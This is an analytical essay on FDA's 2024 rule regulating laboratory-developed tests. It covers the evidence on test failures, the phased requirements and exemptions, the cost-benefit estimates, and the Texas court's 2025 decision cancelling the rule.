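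FDA objected that most of the "approved" tests in this study were actually LDTs, because laboratories had modified them in ways it had not authorized. Kim and colleagues had themselves reported that more than 60% of the laboratories using approved tests had made such changes. They also counted any test from a company that sold an approved one as approved. The study therefore mainly compared LDTs with other LDTs, and it can't settle whether approved tests or LDTs are better. Such frequent modification also makes SPOT/Dx look less like everyday practice.

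Merker and colleagues (2019) studied 111 laboratories that used the newer sequencing methods to look for mutations in solid tumors, and found an overall accuracy of 98.3%. The samples contained ten well-known mutations, each a change to a single letter of DNA and each present in at least 15% of the DNA at its position. A patient's sample may contain much less tumor DNA or a more complicated mutation, and Merker and colleagues called for further studies of those harder cases.

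These results seem to conflict with SPOT/Dx because the two studies' results were summarized differently. Merker and colleagues counted correct answers, while FDA emphasized how many SPOT/Dx laboratories made no mistakes. Suppose a laboratory has a 98% chance of getting each of 50 answers right. Its chance of getting all 50 right is 0.98^50, or about 36%. A group of such laboratories would score about 98% on Merker and colleagues' measure, but only about 36% of them would be error-free, the figure FDA emphasized.

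The example does not account for the worst SPOT/Dx results. If errors were scattered at random, only about one such laboratory in 300 would make five or more mistakes, but nine of the 19 did in the original analysis. Errors were evidently concentrated in some laboratories, which cannot be seen in an average. If 100 laboratories each analyze ten samples and 980 of the 1,000 answers are right, 20 laboratories may have made one mistake each, or two may have got everything wrong. The difference matters to patients because each result usually comes from one laboratory.

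FDA also objected that proficiency testing does not cover the whole testing procedure, that the samples are artificial and often easy, and that laboratories know they are being checked. These are good reasons not to treat a 98% score as a test's accuracy on patients. Some of them also apply to SPOT/Dx, which used artificial samples and whose data files did not test the laboratory work. FDA replies that the SPOT/Dx organizers made their samples as much like real ones as they could.

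Pathologists also cited Benayed and colleagues (2019), a study in which an LDT found what an authorized test could not. The researchers used an unreviewed RNA test to look for rearranged genes in patients with lung cancer, and found 33 patients with complex variants. Ten of them received a drug that targeted the variant, and the researchers reported that eight benefited. FDA did not count patients whose cancer only stayed stable, so it put the benefit at two of 33 patients, or 6%. Dividing by 33 seems unfair to the test, since 23 of those patients never received a targeted drug. FDA's better argument was that authorized tests could have identified eight of the ten who did, and that of the other two, one got worse and one stayed stable. The study gives only a weak reason to value the LDT as a supplement.

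### The tests that nobody examined

FDA learned of problem tests through complaints, news reports, lawsuits and the requests that laboratories chose to submit. The proficiency studies covered only certain kinds of test, at laboratories that took part in a testing program. Neither source provides a representative sample of LDTs, because how a test came to be examined is connected with how good or bad it was likely to look.

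Twenty known failures are compatible with almost any overall failure rate. Suppose there were 10,000 LDTs:

| Faulty tests | Share of faulty tests that anyone discovers | Known failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (0.2%) | 100% | 20 |
| 200 (2%) | 10% | 20 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1% | 20 |

Most LDTs were outside FDA's system for reporting harmful events, so probably only a small share of those events was discovered. Patients often can't tell that a test was wrong. A woman whose test misses a cancer may learn of the cancer a year later and never suspect the test. One commenter quoted a claim from a newspaper opinion article that no court record showed a suit against a laboratory over an LDT result. FDA disagreed, but the suits it described alleged misleading claims about how well tests worked, which is a slightly different complaint. In any case, a lack of lawsuits would be weak evidence that the tests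 were accurate.

Laboratories' submissions have a different bias. A laboratory that volunteers for FDA review may be more confident than most, or may be seeking help with a difficult test. New York State, which reviews many LDTs, told FDA that more than half of laboratories' original applications had deficiencies that prevented approval. This evidence is broader than FDA's, though a first application with missing data may still describe a good test.

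It is also unclear how often patients encounter LDTs. Researchers from ARUP Laboratories and the University of Utah found that 93.9% of the tests ordered in the university's hospital system in 2021 had FDA authorization and about 4% were LDTs. By contrast, Zinberg repeated a suggestion that LDTs may account for as many as half of all tests in the country. The Utah study covers only one academic hospital system in one year, and it counts orders without measuring accuracy. Even a small share of orders can matter, because doctors can use a rarely ordered test to decide whether a patient gets chemotherapy.

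A register of laboratory-developed tests would let researchers estimate what share are faulty. They could draw 300 tests at random and examine each one's data or try it on difficult samples. If they found 30 faulty tests, they could be reasonably confident that the true share was between about 7% and 14%. Without a register, they have no full list to sample from. FDA asked both CMS and the College of American Pathologists, and understood that neither collected one.

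A more practical use for a list is to help FDA identify which laboratories to contact when their tests may be faulty. Several manufacturers reported that high doses of biotin, a common dietary supplement, were making some tests inaccurate. FDA investigated, and manufacturers redesigned the affected tests listed in its database. LDTs could have had the same fault, but they were not in the database, so FDA did not know which laboratories to contact. Some LDTs may still be giving wrong results because of biotin.

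The evidence does not establish the error rate of LDTs as a whole, whether it is higher than that of reviewed tests, or whether it has risen over time. It does rule out some commenters' claim that there is no problem with LDTs. It also makes it unlikely that most laboratories are bad at finding common cancer mutations, at least in prepared samples. Neither finding generalizes to the thousands of other tests that laboratories have built.

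Several commenters wanted FDA to gather better information before it imposed premarket review. One suggested first requiring laboratories to register their tests and report harmful events, and then deciding on the rest. This was sensible because it would have produced the missing data and cost laboratories much less than full review. FDA replied that it already knew enough, that a more precise count would not change its concerns, and that waiting would put more patients at risk. It also cited a Supreme Court decision that agencies have no general duty to conduct their own statistical studies before making a rule.

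## What the 2024 rule would have required

FDA published its final rule, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests*, on May 6, 2024. The agency's definition of in vitro diagnostic products already called them devices, and the rule added ten words to specify that this held even when a laboratory made them. FDA maintained that the addition did not change the law, because the Act's definition of a device does not depend on who makes it.

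The preamble mattered most to laboratories. In it, FDA announced that it would withdraw enforcement discretion in five stages over four years, with exemptions. FDA reserved the right to revise the exemptions through guidance, without writing another rule.

### Five stages

| Stage | Start | What laboratories would have had to do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 6, 2025 | Keep complaint files, and report harmful events and safety-related corrections or withdrawals to FDA |
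| 2 | May 6, 2026 | Register with FDA, list their tests, and follow its rules on labeling and on studies of unproven tests |
| 3 | May 6, 2027 | Meet quality requirements for designing and making tests |
| 4 | November 6, 2027 | Apply for premarket review of high-risk tests |
| 5 | May 6, 2028 | Apply for premarket review of moderate-risk tests, and of any low-risk tests that need it |

FDA put incident reports first because it wanted to find harmful tests as soon as it could. Laboratories already investigate complaints under CLIA, but each one sees only its own. FDA could have pooled reports from many laboratories and found faults that none of them would spot alone. Laboratories would have had to list their tests before premarket review began so that FDA could plan for the applications. They would also have had to provide labels telling doctors what each test was for, how well it performed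 and where it was unreliable.

The third stage mostly covered test design. A laboratory would have needed procedures for writing a test's specifications, checking that the test met them, and confirming that the specifications suited the test's users. FDA had found that design errors caused 44% of the quality problems behind voluntary device recalls between 1983 and 1989. For tests that a single laboratory made and used, FDA planned to enforce only the quality requirements that CLIA did not already address in some form.

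A laboratory that applied for review by the deadline could have kept using its test while FDA decided. For example, a laboratory that launched a high-risk cancer test in June 2026 would have had to report harmful events from the start and apply by November 6, 2027, but it could have kept testing patients throughout. If it had launched the same test a month after that deadline, it would have needed FDA's approval before testing the first patient.

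None of this happened, because the Texas court cancelled the rule five weeks before the first stage.

### Which tests FDA would have exempted

FDA's 2023 proposal fully exempted only a few narrow groups of tests. The final rule added several more exemptions, including one for existing tests. *It's Official*, in the trade publication Pink Sheet, described that exemption as "broader-than-expected".

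That exemption covered tests that laboratories already offered when the rule came out. FDA would not have required premarket review for these tests and would have enforced only the record-keeping part of its quality rules. Laboratories would still have had to list and label the tests and report harmful events. FDA also planned to ask for each test's labeling, with a summary of its supporting evidence, and to act against tests that looked doubtful.

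The main reason was cost. FDA estimated that the first two stages would cost about $9,500 per test on average, while premarket review and the quality requirements would cost about $3 million. FDA concluded that many laboratories would drop good tests rather than pay. Some patients also need the same test for years. Thyroid hormone results, for example, can differ between laboratories' tests, so a doctor monitoring thyroid disease needs a consistent source. FDA considered giving laboratories more time or reviewing only the high-risk existing tests, but decided that neither would reduce the burden enough.

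An existing test would have lost its protection if the laboratory changed it, all at once or gradually, in any of these ways:

- It gave the test a new use, such as a different disease or group of patients.
- It altered the principle on which the test worked, for example by changing a critical ingredient in the reaction.
- It adopted significantly different technology. FDA's examples included adding artificial intelligence to the test's algorithm, automating a manual procedure, and sequencing a whole genome instead of selected parts.
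- It made the test's performance or safety specifications worse.

The modified test would then have needed premarket review and a fuller set of quality controls.

FDA would also have waived premarket review, but no other duty, for LDTs that New York State had approved. New York reviews the analytical and clinical validity of tests run on samples from the state, even when the laboratory is elsewhere. FDA and New York had worked together on the first tumor-profiling test that FDA authorized and had largely agreed, so a second review seemed a poor use of staff. The waiver would have applied only to the version that New York had approved, because some laboratories run a different version for patients in other states.

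The exemption for unmet needs had the most conditions. The laboratory had to belong to the health system treating the patient, a doctor with privileges in that system had to order the test, and there had to be no available FDA-authorized test that met the patient's needs. A hospital could have used its own test on a child if the authorized test was only for adults, or in an urgent case if its own test took hours and the authorized one took days. It could not have used the exemption merely because its test was cheaper or more accurate. The exemption would have ended once FDA authorized a suitable alternative.

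FDA thought that few laboratories would pay for review of a test with a tiny market. It also expected contact between doctors and laboratory staff at the same institution to catch some errors. One laboratory director had told FDA that doctors asked three to ten questions a week. FDA conceded that this contact would catch errors only after a patient had received a result, so it would mainly help later patients.

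The FDA planned to leave "1976-Type LDTs" entirely alone because they still had the main features behind its original policy: manual work by specialists in a single laboratory, using legally marketed components. For example, a pathologist might stain a tissue sample with antibodies and read the slide without automated help.

The rule also fully exempted tests for matching transplant donors with recipients, forensic tests, and LDTs that the military and veterans' health systems ran for their own patients. It gave certain tests for rare blood types a partial exemption like the one for existing tests.

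All these exemptions were exercises of enforcement discretion, so in FDA's view a laboratory relying on one would have been in the same legal position as before the rule.

### How many tests and applications

Without a register, FDA had to estimate how many tests the rule would affect. Its economic analysis, *Laboratory Developed Tests Final Rule*, started with the 11,808 US laboratories that CLIA permits to perform complex testing. About 50 of the roughly 500 such laboratories in New York offered an LDT with state approval. Applying that 10% to the whole country gave 1,181 laboratories. New York's laboratories offered an average of 67 LDTs each, which gave a national total of 79,114.

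FDA based its estimate of 79,114 tests on 1,181 laboratories and a New York average of about 67 tests per laboratory. Commenters suggested averages from 13 to 310. FDA got its range for the total, from 39,557 to 158,227 tests, by halving and doubling its estimate of the number of laboratories, so the range is only a rough indication of the agency's uncertainty.

FDA also expected the rule to affect 10,013 "new" tests a year. Its assumptions imply that about 7,650 of these would be wholly new, and about 2,360 would be existing tests that laboratories had changed enough to need review.

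Far fewer would have reached FDA's reviewers. FDA assumed that about half of LDTs were low-risk tests that needed no premarket review. It also subtracted tests covered by its exemptions and applications that accredited outside reviewers would handle. The table compares the remainder with FDA's average yearly load for all medical devices from 2017 to 2021. De Novo requests are for low- or moderate-risk devices with no comparable product already on the market.

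| Type of application | Usual yearly load, all devices | Expected yearly from LDTs | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full approval, for high-risk devices | 73 | 103 | 141% |
| 510(k) | 3,877 | 1,090 | 28% |
| De Novo | 66 | 267 | 405% |
| Total | 4,016 | 1,460 | 36% |

The total makes the increase look more manageable than it was, because the largest percentage increases were in full approvals and De Novo requests, which usually take more work than a 510(k).

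### Costs, and benefits that were hard to estimate

FDA's central estimate of the rule's cost was about $1.3 billion a year, with a range of $566 million to $3.56 billion. It projected a total cost of $12.57 billion to $78.99 billion over two decades. Its central estimate of the benefits was about $3.5 billion a year, with a range of $0.99 billion to $11.1 billion. The central estimate of the benefits is almost three times that of the costs, but the lowest estimate of the benefits is below the central estimate of the costs.

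FDA's calculation for cancer shows why the range was so wide. It started with an estimated 20,863 deaths a year from misdiagnosed cancer outside New York. It then assumed that:

- 91% of these patients had taken a diagnostic test;
- 10% of those tested had taken an LDT;
- 38% of those LDTs were problematic;
- 50% of the problematic tests led to an error that an authorized test would have avoided; and
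- 90% of the affected patients would have received treatment after a correct diagnosis.

Multiplying these together gives about 325 avoidable harms a year, or 24 with FDA's low assumptions and 4,244 with its high ones.

The 38% is especially debatable. It averages the 22% of early COVID-19 test requests that had significant problems with both design and intended use and the 54% of applications that New York did not approve at first. New York approved another 33% of all applications in the second round, after laboratories sent more information. But some of the problems were real. New York's reviewers found that one laboratory's test for cytomegalovirus, a virus that can endanger transplant patients, had a design flaw that let it detect only two of the four subtypes. The laboratory redesigned the test to detect all four.

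FDA originally assumed that half of patients who took diagnostic tests took LDTs. It cut this to 10% after commenters cited the Utah study, in which LDTs made up about 4% of orders. This and other changes reduced the estimated benefit from fewer cancer deaths to about one-fiftieth of its earlier value. FDA then added a fuller estimate for heart and circulatory disease, which accounted for more than three-quarters of the final estimated health benefits. FDA was right to revise its figures in response to criticism, but an estimate that fell so far between drafts is weak evidence that the benefits would exceed the costs.

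### Objections and replies

Gibbs and Javitt (2023), lawyers for a coalition of laboratories and their suppliers, argued that FDA could not handle the applications the proposed rule would generate, because laboratories would have to submit their existing tests as well as new ones. FDA's own projections showed that one year's applications from laboratories would far exceed its usual load for all devices. Gibbs and Javitt noted that the agency had already struggled with a smaller surge of COVID-19 tests.

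FDA replied that the COVID-19 surge in submissions had been unexpected, but that it would have more than three years to prepare for this one. The exemption for existing tests removed most of the initial submissions. FDA also planned to move many high-risk tests into a lower risk class and expected outside reviewers to handle half of the 510(k) applications from laboratories. It would also have time to negotiate new user fees with the industry before review began.

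This addressed the fear of a sudden surge in work well, but it was less effective for the yearly workload. FDA expected the rule to cost the agency about $121 million a year, and fees at their current level would have covered only 30% to 40% of that. FDA would have needed higher fees or other new funding to cover the rest.

Gibbs and Javitt also warned that patients would lose access to tests. They calculated from FDA's data that laboratories with annual receipts under $10 million offered almost 13,000 LDTs, and argued that very few of these laboratories could afford to comply. FDA had suggested that larger laboratories or kit manufacturers might fill the gaps. That was optimistic for rare diseases, because sometimes only one laboratory in the country offers a test for such a disease, and a larger company has little reason to take over a test that loses money.

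The final exemptions protected those existing tests, but they did much less for independent laboratories that wanted to develop new ones. These laboratories could not use the exemption for unmet needs because they did not belong to a health system. FDA already had a special approval route for devices that serve few patients, but it had approved only six diagnostic tests that way in more than 30 years. FDA defended the narrower exemption by arguing that independent laboratories lack the close contact with treating doctors that health-system laboratories have. It also acknowledged that the cost of approval would make smaller laboratories less likely to innovate.

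Hospitals wanted a broader exemption. FDA issued the rule over the American Hospital Association's objection, according to McCarter & English's *FDA Expands Oversight to Laboratory Tests in Hospitals*. Many commenters argued that laboratories at academic medical centers were safer because their staff could consult patients' records and speak to their doctors. One hospital laboratory director described investigating conflicting results from an outside laboratory, which kept offering its test, unaware of the problem.

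FDA accepted part of this argument but refused to exempt every hospital LDT, because some would compete with authorized tests that had better evidence. It also required the laboratory and the hospital to have the same corporate owner, so that they would share responsibility and possible liability for the patient. A laboratory serving an affiliated hospital with a different owner would not have qualified. FDA's general position was reasonable, because a doctor who can question a surprising result may never notice a wrong one that looks plausible.

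Laboratories also feared that review would slow improvements to their tests. In a survey by the Association of Pathology Chairs, 36 of 39 respondents predicted less innovation. The survey was small and its respondents had a stake in the outcome, but review could plausibly have had this effect. FDA estimated that an application would cost between about $250,000 and $4.5 million. A laboratory could have avoided that cost by leaving an old test unchanged, even when new technology would have improved it.

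FDA replied that only significant changes would need review, and it added an exemption for minor changes to many tests made by other companies. It also argued that kit manufacturers would innovate more if laboratories could no longer copy their tests without review. The review requirement might have led to more new kits, but laboratories would still have had a reason not to change their own old tests.

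### What the exemptions gave up

FDA had justified the rule with examples of faulty LDTs already in use, and then exempted most tests already in use from premarket review. It projected how the share of tests without review or full quality controls would shrink as laboratories replaced and modified them:

| Year after publication | Share of tests still exempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 33% |
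| 20 | 10% |

Even in the fifth year, with every stage of the rule in force, most LDTs would still have been exempt from some of its requirements. FDA assumed that listing, labels and incident reports would deliver half of the rule's benefits for these tests. It had no firm basis for that figure and also tried 25% and 75%.

The rule would still have been useful despite its exemptions. For existing tests, FDA kept the inexpensive requirements and dropped the expensive ones. It would have had a list of LDTs for the first time, and could have contacted the right laboratories about a fault like the one biotin caused. This approach was close to the suggestion that FDA register tests and collect incident reports before deciding on anything more, except that FDA would have gone on to review new tests without waiting to learn from the registrations and reports. Follow-up was the weak point, because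 FDA would have needed staff to check the labeling of tens of thousands of tests for signs of trouble, and it was partly counting on laboratories to report problems with their competitors' tests.

The exemptions did not satisfy the laboratories, because no exemption could meet their objection that FDA lacked the authority to regulate LDTs at all. According to RAPS's *FDA issues long-awaited LDT final rule*, the American Clinical Laboratory Association was "disappointed" and maintained that FDA needed new legislation. The device manufacturers' association AdvaMed praised the rule as "significant progress" but still wanted Congress to pass the VALID Act.

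## Product or service: why the court struck the rule down

The American Clinical Laboratory Association sued FDA on May 29, 2024, about three weeks after the rule came out, and the Association for Molecular Pathology filed its own suit in August. Judge Sean Jordan of the Eastern District of Texas heard the two cases together as *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. FDA*. The laboratories claimed that FDA had no authority over LDTs, and that the rule was arbitrary even if it did. The law firm Ropes & Gray reports that many people were surprised when the government kept defending the rule after the administration changed in January 2025.

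On March 31, 2025, Jordan ruled for the laboratories on the question of authority. He reasoned that every word Congress used to define a device names a physical thing, while an LDT is a professional service in which no product changes hands. He added that Congress had given laboratories a separate law, CLIA, and had repeatedly declined to pass bills about LDTs, and that if FDA were right, ordinary laboratory work would have been criminal for decades. Jordan considered the text of the Act sufficient by itself and treated the other arguments as reinforcement.

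### A judge's own reading of the law

Under the *Chevron* doctrine, named after a 1984 Supreme Court case, federal judges had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it was in charge of, even if they preferred another. The Supreme Court ended this deference in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, less than two months after FDA issued its rule. Judges must now decide for themselves which reading is best.

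Courts may still learn from an agency's view, especially if the agency formed it around the time Congress passed the law and has held it ever since. In its October 2024 brief, FDA said that its view of LDTs met both conditions, pointing to its 1973 definition of diagnostic products, which included "systems". But Jordan found that FDA had claimed no authority over laboratories' testing until 1992. The 1973 definition is decent evidence that FDA thought it could regulate systems, but much weaker evidence that anyone there was thinking about systems that nobody sold.

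Papagiannopoulos suggests that FDA might have won under *Chevron*. That is possible, but *Chevron* helped an agency only when the statute was ambiguous, and both sides argued that the Act was clear. FDA said it covered LDTs, the laboratories said it didn't, and Jordan agreed with the laboratories. A judge that sure of the text could have ruled the same way in 2023, when *Chevron* still applied. *Loper Bright* would have mattered more to a judge with doubts, who could no longer uphold the rule just because FDA's reading was reasonable.

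### Does a roomful of equipment add up to a device?

Under the Act, a device can be an instrument, implement, machine, implant or in vitro reagent, an "apparatus" or "contrivance", or any "similar or related article". Components and accessories count too. Jordan consulted dictionaries and concluded that each of these words, including the catch-all "article", refers to something tangible.

According to Ropes & Gray, Jordan also rejected an argument that "apparatus" and "contrivance" could cover intangible processes. FDA's main argument was instead that the court did not need to decide whether a device could be intangible, because a laboratory's test consists of tangible objects, such as chemicals and instruments, that work together to produce a result. The Merriam-Webster dictionary, which FDA cited, defines an apparatus as a set of materials or equipment designed for a particular use, and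 gives a heating system as an example of a system. A boiler, pipes and radiators make up one heating system even if they come from three different companies.

FDA also relied on *United States v. Bacto-Unidisk* (1969), in which the Supreme Court read the Act broadly enough to cover paper discs that laboratories used to find out which antibiotic would work on a patient's infection. The agency also pointed out that the laboratories' position would, oddly, let it check the chemicals and instruments separately but not the combination that produces the diagnosis.

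Jordan answered that FDA had conflated a packaged COVID-19 test kit, which is a product, with a laboratory's "assortment of physical tools that laboratory professionals use in transient relationships". He reasoned that FDA could not turn this assortment into a device by inventing the term "IVD test system".

Packaging is a poor basis for deciding whether a test is a device. FDA's *Defendants' Combined Summary Judgment Reply* (2024) noted that most kits do not contain everything a laboratory needs to run the test either. The laboratory supplies the missing instruments or chemicals, and FDA's regulations have allowed for this since 1973. If a test counted as a device only when all its parts came in one box, FDA would lose authority over most kits as well.

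But the word "transient" points to a real weakness in FDA's position. A laboratory may use one sequencing machine for a cancer test in the morning and a test for an inherited disease in the afternoon, with many of the same chemicals. The tests differ mainly in their procedures: which genes to examine, how to prepare the sample and what counts as a positive result. FDA itself said in its brief that a test system differs from a mere collection of objects because of its specifications, its instructions and the intention to produce a single result, none of which is physical. The parts of an LDT are tangible, as FDA said, but the difference between one test and another is mostly information.

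FDA's reading of "apparatus" was plausible, but not the only plausible one. The textual question is harder to decide than either side, or the judge, admitted.

### X-rays, surgery and the sale of a result

Jordan described LDTs as tests "developed, validated, and performed by trained professionals within a single clinical laboratory". Tribe and Clement (2015) had used almost the same phrase, with "highly" before "trained", in a white paper opposing FDA's 2014 draft guidance. The white paper appears on the American Clinical Laboratory Association's website. Describing an LDT as something professionals perform makes it sound like a service, while FDA's term "test system" makes it sound like a product.

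The laboratory sells no physical product, Jordan reasoned, and the doctor who orders the test never comes to own anything except a result. The opinion offers two comparisons:

- A radiologist who reads an x-ray depends on a device, the x-ray machine, but is providing a service that FDA does not regulate.
- A heart surgeon who repairs a valve uses instruments and sutures, but this does not make the operation a device.

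If using tools to produce a medical result amounted to manufacturing a device, FDA could regulate nearly every examination and procedure in medicine.

FDA replied that it wanted to regulate how tests are designed, not how they are run. Its example was a cardiologist who discovers, while placing a stent (a small tube that holds an artery open), that the stent is defective. The cardiologist is performing a service, but the quality of the stent's design is separate from the cardiologist's skill. Similarly, a test for a protein that has nothing to do with the disease is useless no matter how carefully the laboratory runs it.

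This reply weakens the x-ray comparison. The radiologist uses a machine built by another company, and FDA regulates that company. In a fair comparison, the hospital would design its own x-ray machine and use it on its own patients, and it is far from obvious that the machine would then stop being a device.

Surgery is a better comparison. Suppose a surgeon invents a new way to repair a heart valve, using instruments that any hospital has. If the operation is badly designed, patients could die even when it is performed skillfully. FDA doesn't review operations, even though this one has a design, a physical set of tools and an intended medical use. FDA answered that its rule did not cover surgery, and that the parts of a test, unlike a surgeon's tools, are meant to function together as a single apparatus. This answer restates FDA's conclusion more than it explains it. A laboratory that assembles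 a test from other companies' instruments and chemicals looks a lot like the surgeon.

FDA also replied that selling results instead of kits is only a business model. A patient faces the same risk of a wrong result whether the hospital runs the laboratory's test itself or sends the blood to the laboratory.

This is a very strong objection to the policy but a weaker one to Jordan's reading of the law, because Congress can make a duty depend on a sale. The Association for Molecular Pathology argued that Congress had done so, since manufacturers must list their devices and submit 510(k) applications only for products in "commercial distribution". FDA thought that supplying the use of a test for money was commercial distribution, and cited a 1975 Senate report to show that Congress had meant to cover "diagnostic services" sold for a fee. It also pointed out that full premarket approval, for the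 riskiest devices, does not depend on commercial distribution.

The Act also contains some evidence that a thing can be a device without being sold. It exempts practitioners who make devices solely for their own practice, which Congress would hardly have needed to do if a product became a device only when it was transferred to someone else. This does not prove that an LDT is a physical thing, but it suggests that the court should have given less weight to the absence of a sale.

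A smaller dispute concerned duties that are hard to apply to a service. For instance, the Act requires a label on a device's container and lets FDA order a manufacturer to refund the purchase price. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank that filed a brief supporting the laboratories, asked how anyone could refund the price of a test that nobody had bought. FDA replied that a refund was possible, and that the Act can still cover a device even if one of its duties doesn't apply. FDA seems right on the second point, because the labeling requirement applies only to devices "in package form", so Congress evidently expected some to come without a package.

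### The law that Congress wrote for laboratories

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in 1938, a first law on clinical laboratories in 1967, the device amendments in 1976 and CLIA in 1988. Jordan saw this alternation as a sign that Congress had treated the safety of devices and the accuracy of laboratory testing as separate problems with separate solutions.

The best evidence for this is a House committee's 1988 report on CLIA. The committee described existing federal regulation of laboratories as two programs, the 1967 law and Medicare, and left FDA out. It wanted a "unified regulatory mechanism". Jordan concluded that if FDA already had power over laboratories' tests in 1988, CLIA would have been largely or entirely pointless.

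FDA answered that CLIA covers how well a laboratory performs its tests, while device law covers whether the tests themselves are safe and effective. CMS has said that it checks analytical validity under CLIA but not clinical validity. In FDA's example, a blood test for Alzheimer's disease could satisfy CLIA by accurately detecting a protein, even if the protein had no meaningful connection with the disease.

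The Association for Molecular Pathology replied that Congress had required "valid and reliable" testing in CLIA, and that this must include clinical validity. It added that Medicare's contractors consider whether a test is safe and effective before paying for it. But CMS reads "valid" as meaning analytically valid, and Medicare's contractors decide whether to pay for a test, not whether a laboratory may offer it. Because Medicare's population is mostly elderly, the contractors could go years without reviewing a test for pregnant women.

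Ropes & Gray criticizes the court for failing to "engage meaningfully" with this distinction, and the consumer group CSPI (2025) told FDA in a letter that the court had misunderstood CLIA's role. They have a good case, and this is the weakest step in the opinion. CLIA would still have served a purpose if FDA had reviewed every LDT, because even laboratories that run only FDA-reviewed kits need qualified staff, quality controls and regular accuracy checks, all of which CLIA requires.

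However, the gap does not show that FDA was right. Congress may have left clinical validity to doctors and laboratories on purpose, or it may not have thought about it. FDA also cited a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz*, under which anyone who claims that one statute displaces another carries a "heavy burden". That would have been a good answer if Jordan had held that CLIA took away FDA's authority over LDTs, but he treated CLIA as a sign that FDA never had that authority.

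Jordan found further support in bills that Congress had failed to pass. The most helpful to the laboratories was a 2007 bill under which any LDT "shall be deemed to be a device", a provision that would seem unnecessary if LDTs were already devices. FDA replied that the bill would also have given LDTs their own risk classes and review requirements, so Congress had never voted down anything like the 2024 rule. The failure of the VITAL Act equally supports the opposite inference, that LDTs were already devices.

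### Fifty years of unprosecuted crime

Violating the Act can be a crime, in some cases a felony. Jordan reasoned that, on FDA's account of enforcement discretion, tens of thousands of laboratory professionals would have been openly breaking the law for almost fifty years, protected only by a policy that FDA could revoke at any time. The opinion calls this consequence "implausible" and treats it as "extra icing on a cake already frosted", a final reason to doubt FDA's reading when the earlier reasons were already enough.

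FDA concentrated on a narrower point, the American Clinical Laboratory Association's appeal to the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve an ambiguous criminal law in favor of the accused. FDA said the Act was not ambiguous, and Jordan agreed that lenity did not apply. But FDA never had an easy answer to the wider point, because that point followed from the agency's own warnings that noncompliant tests were illegal.

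Jordan exaggerated by writing that the entire sector would have been breaking the law. FDA estimated that only about a tenth of the laboratories that may perform complex tests offered LDTs. It is also not unusual for officials to tolerate something the law forbids. Driving five miles an hour over the speed limit is illegal, for example, even if police don't ticket drivers for it.

Still, it is hard to believe that Congress made the daily work of a respected profession illegal in 1976 without anyone there mentioning it. The claim became less plausible the longer FDA left the requirements unenforced. This enforcement discretion had avoided conflict with laboratories for decades, but it counted against the agency in court.

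### Questions the court left open

The court did not decide whether the rule was a good idea. The laboratories had argued that FDA relied on poor evidence and ignored how much they depended on the old policy, which would have made the rule "arbitrary and capricious" and therefore unlawful. Jordan did not need to decide that claim after finding that FDA lacked authority. No court has weighed the examples of problem tests FDA collected, the studies in which laboratories did well, or FDA's estimates of costs and benefits.

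Jordan also declined to apply the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear permission from Congress to decide a matter of great economic or political significance, and a plausible reading of an old statute isn't enough. The laboratories said that reorganizing their whole profession was such a matter. FDA said that the rule would cost private parties about $1.17 billion a year, while recent cases under the doctrine had involved hundreds of billions. Jordan found the plain text sufficient, but remarked in a nonbinding footnote that the doctrine favors leaving decisions of this size to Congress, which gives some idea of how Jordan might have ruled on the question.

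### Vacatur, and no appeal

FDA had asked for a chance to argue about the remedy if it lost, and suggested that the court might protect only the laboratories that had sued, or send the rule back for repair while leaving it in force. Jordan chose vacatur, an order that cancels a rule for everyone. The federal appeals court that covers Texas treats vacatur as the default remedy for an unlawful rule. Limiting relief to the associations would have been impractical because their members were so numerous and varied. Jordan also saw "no likelihood that FDA can justify its decision on remand", because Congress had never given FDA the authority and better reasoning could not change that.

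The government had 60 days to appeal, but FDA announced on its website that it would not. It formally rescinded the rule on September 19, 2025. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) deletes the ten words that the 2024 rule added to the definition of diagnostic products. FDA called the change "ministerial" and made it without inviting comments. FDA's web page *Laboratory Developed Tests* now lists the 2024 rule among its "historical" links.

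FDA still had to estimate what the country would gain and lose. It took its figures from 2024, adjusted them for inflation and reversed the signs:

| Effect of cancelling the rule | Central estimate, per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits lost | $3.7 billion | $1.0 billion to $11.8 billion |
| Costs saved | $1.4 billion | $0.7 billion to $3.9 billion |

On FDA's central estimates, the public loses about two and a half times as much as it saves. FDA pointed out that the ranges overlap, so the country might come out ahead, and that the figures leave out any effect on innovation. These are the same shaky estimates as before, and reversing their direction doesn't make them more reliable. Even so, it is unusual for an agency to count an action as deregulation, as FDA did here, when its own best guess is that the action does more harm than good.

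The restored regulation still defines diagnostic products, including "systems", as devices, and FDA had insisted in 2024 that this wording already covered LDTs. FDA did not withdraw that claim in the rescission notice. It cited the court's order as the reason for the change and took no position on whether the court was right.

Jordan sits on a district court, the lowest level of the federal system, and no appeals court has reviewed the decision. Judges elsewhere may find the opinion persuasive, but they do not have to follow it. Jordan also denied the laboratories' request for an injunction forbidding FDA to regulate their testing as a device. In *United States v. Mendoza* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government's loss in one case generally does not prevent it from arguing the same point against someone who was not part of that case. A future FDA could, in principle, sue a laboratory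 outside the two associations in another state and make its argument about "apparatus" again.

Papagiannopoulos thinks the court's reasoning effectively rules out any new attempt by FDA to regulate laboratory-developed tests without new legislation, and calls the decision "decisive, if not necessarily final". That seems right as a practical forecast, because laboratories could challenge any new rule before the same court, and one victory there would again cancel it nationwide. But FDA is held back partly by its own choice not to appeal, and a later administration could choose differently.

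### What FDA still regulates

FDA keeps its authority over test kits, including kits that a laboratory makes and sells to others, and over the instruments and chemicals that laboratories buy. Some of those instruments and chemicals are labeled for research only. Arnold & Porter's *Oversight of Laboratory Developed Tests One Year After ACLA v. FDA* notes that FDA can act against a manufacturer that promotes such products for diagnosing patients. That gives the agency some indirect influence over LDTs, since many laboratories build tests from research-only parts. The law firm reports that FDA has used its remaining powers sparingly, perhaps because it is wary of another lawsuit.

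The distinction between products and services is easy to apply at the extremes and gets harder in between:

| Arrangement | FDA's authority after the ruling |
|---|---|
| A company or laboratory sells a test kit | Yes |
| A laboratory designs a test and runs it itself | No |
| A laboratory mails out sample-collection kits and runs its own test on what comes back | Probably over the collection kit, but not over the test |
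| One company designs a test and another company's laboratory runs it | Unclear |
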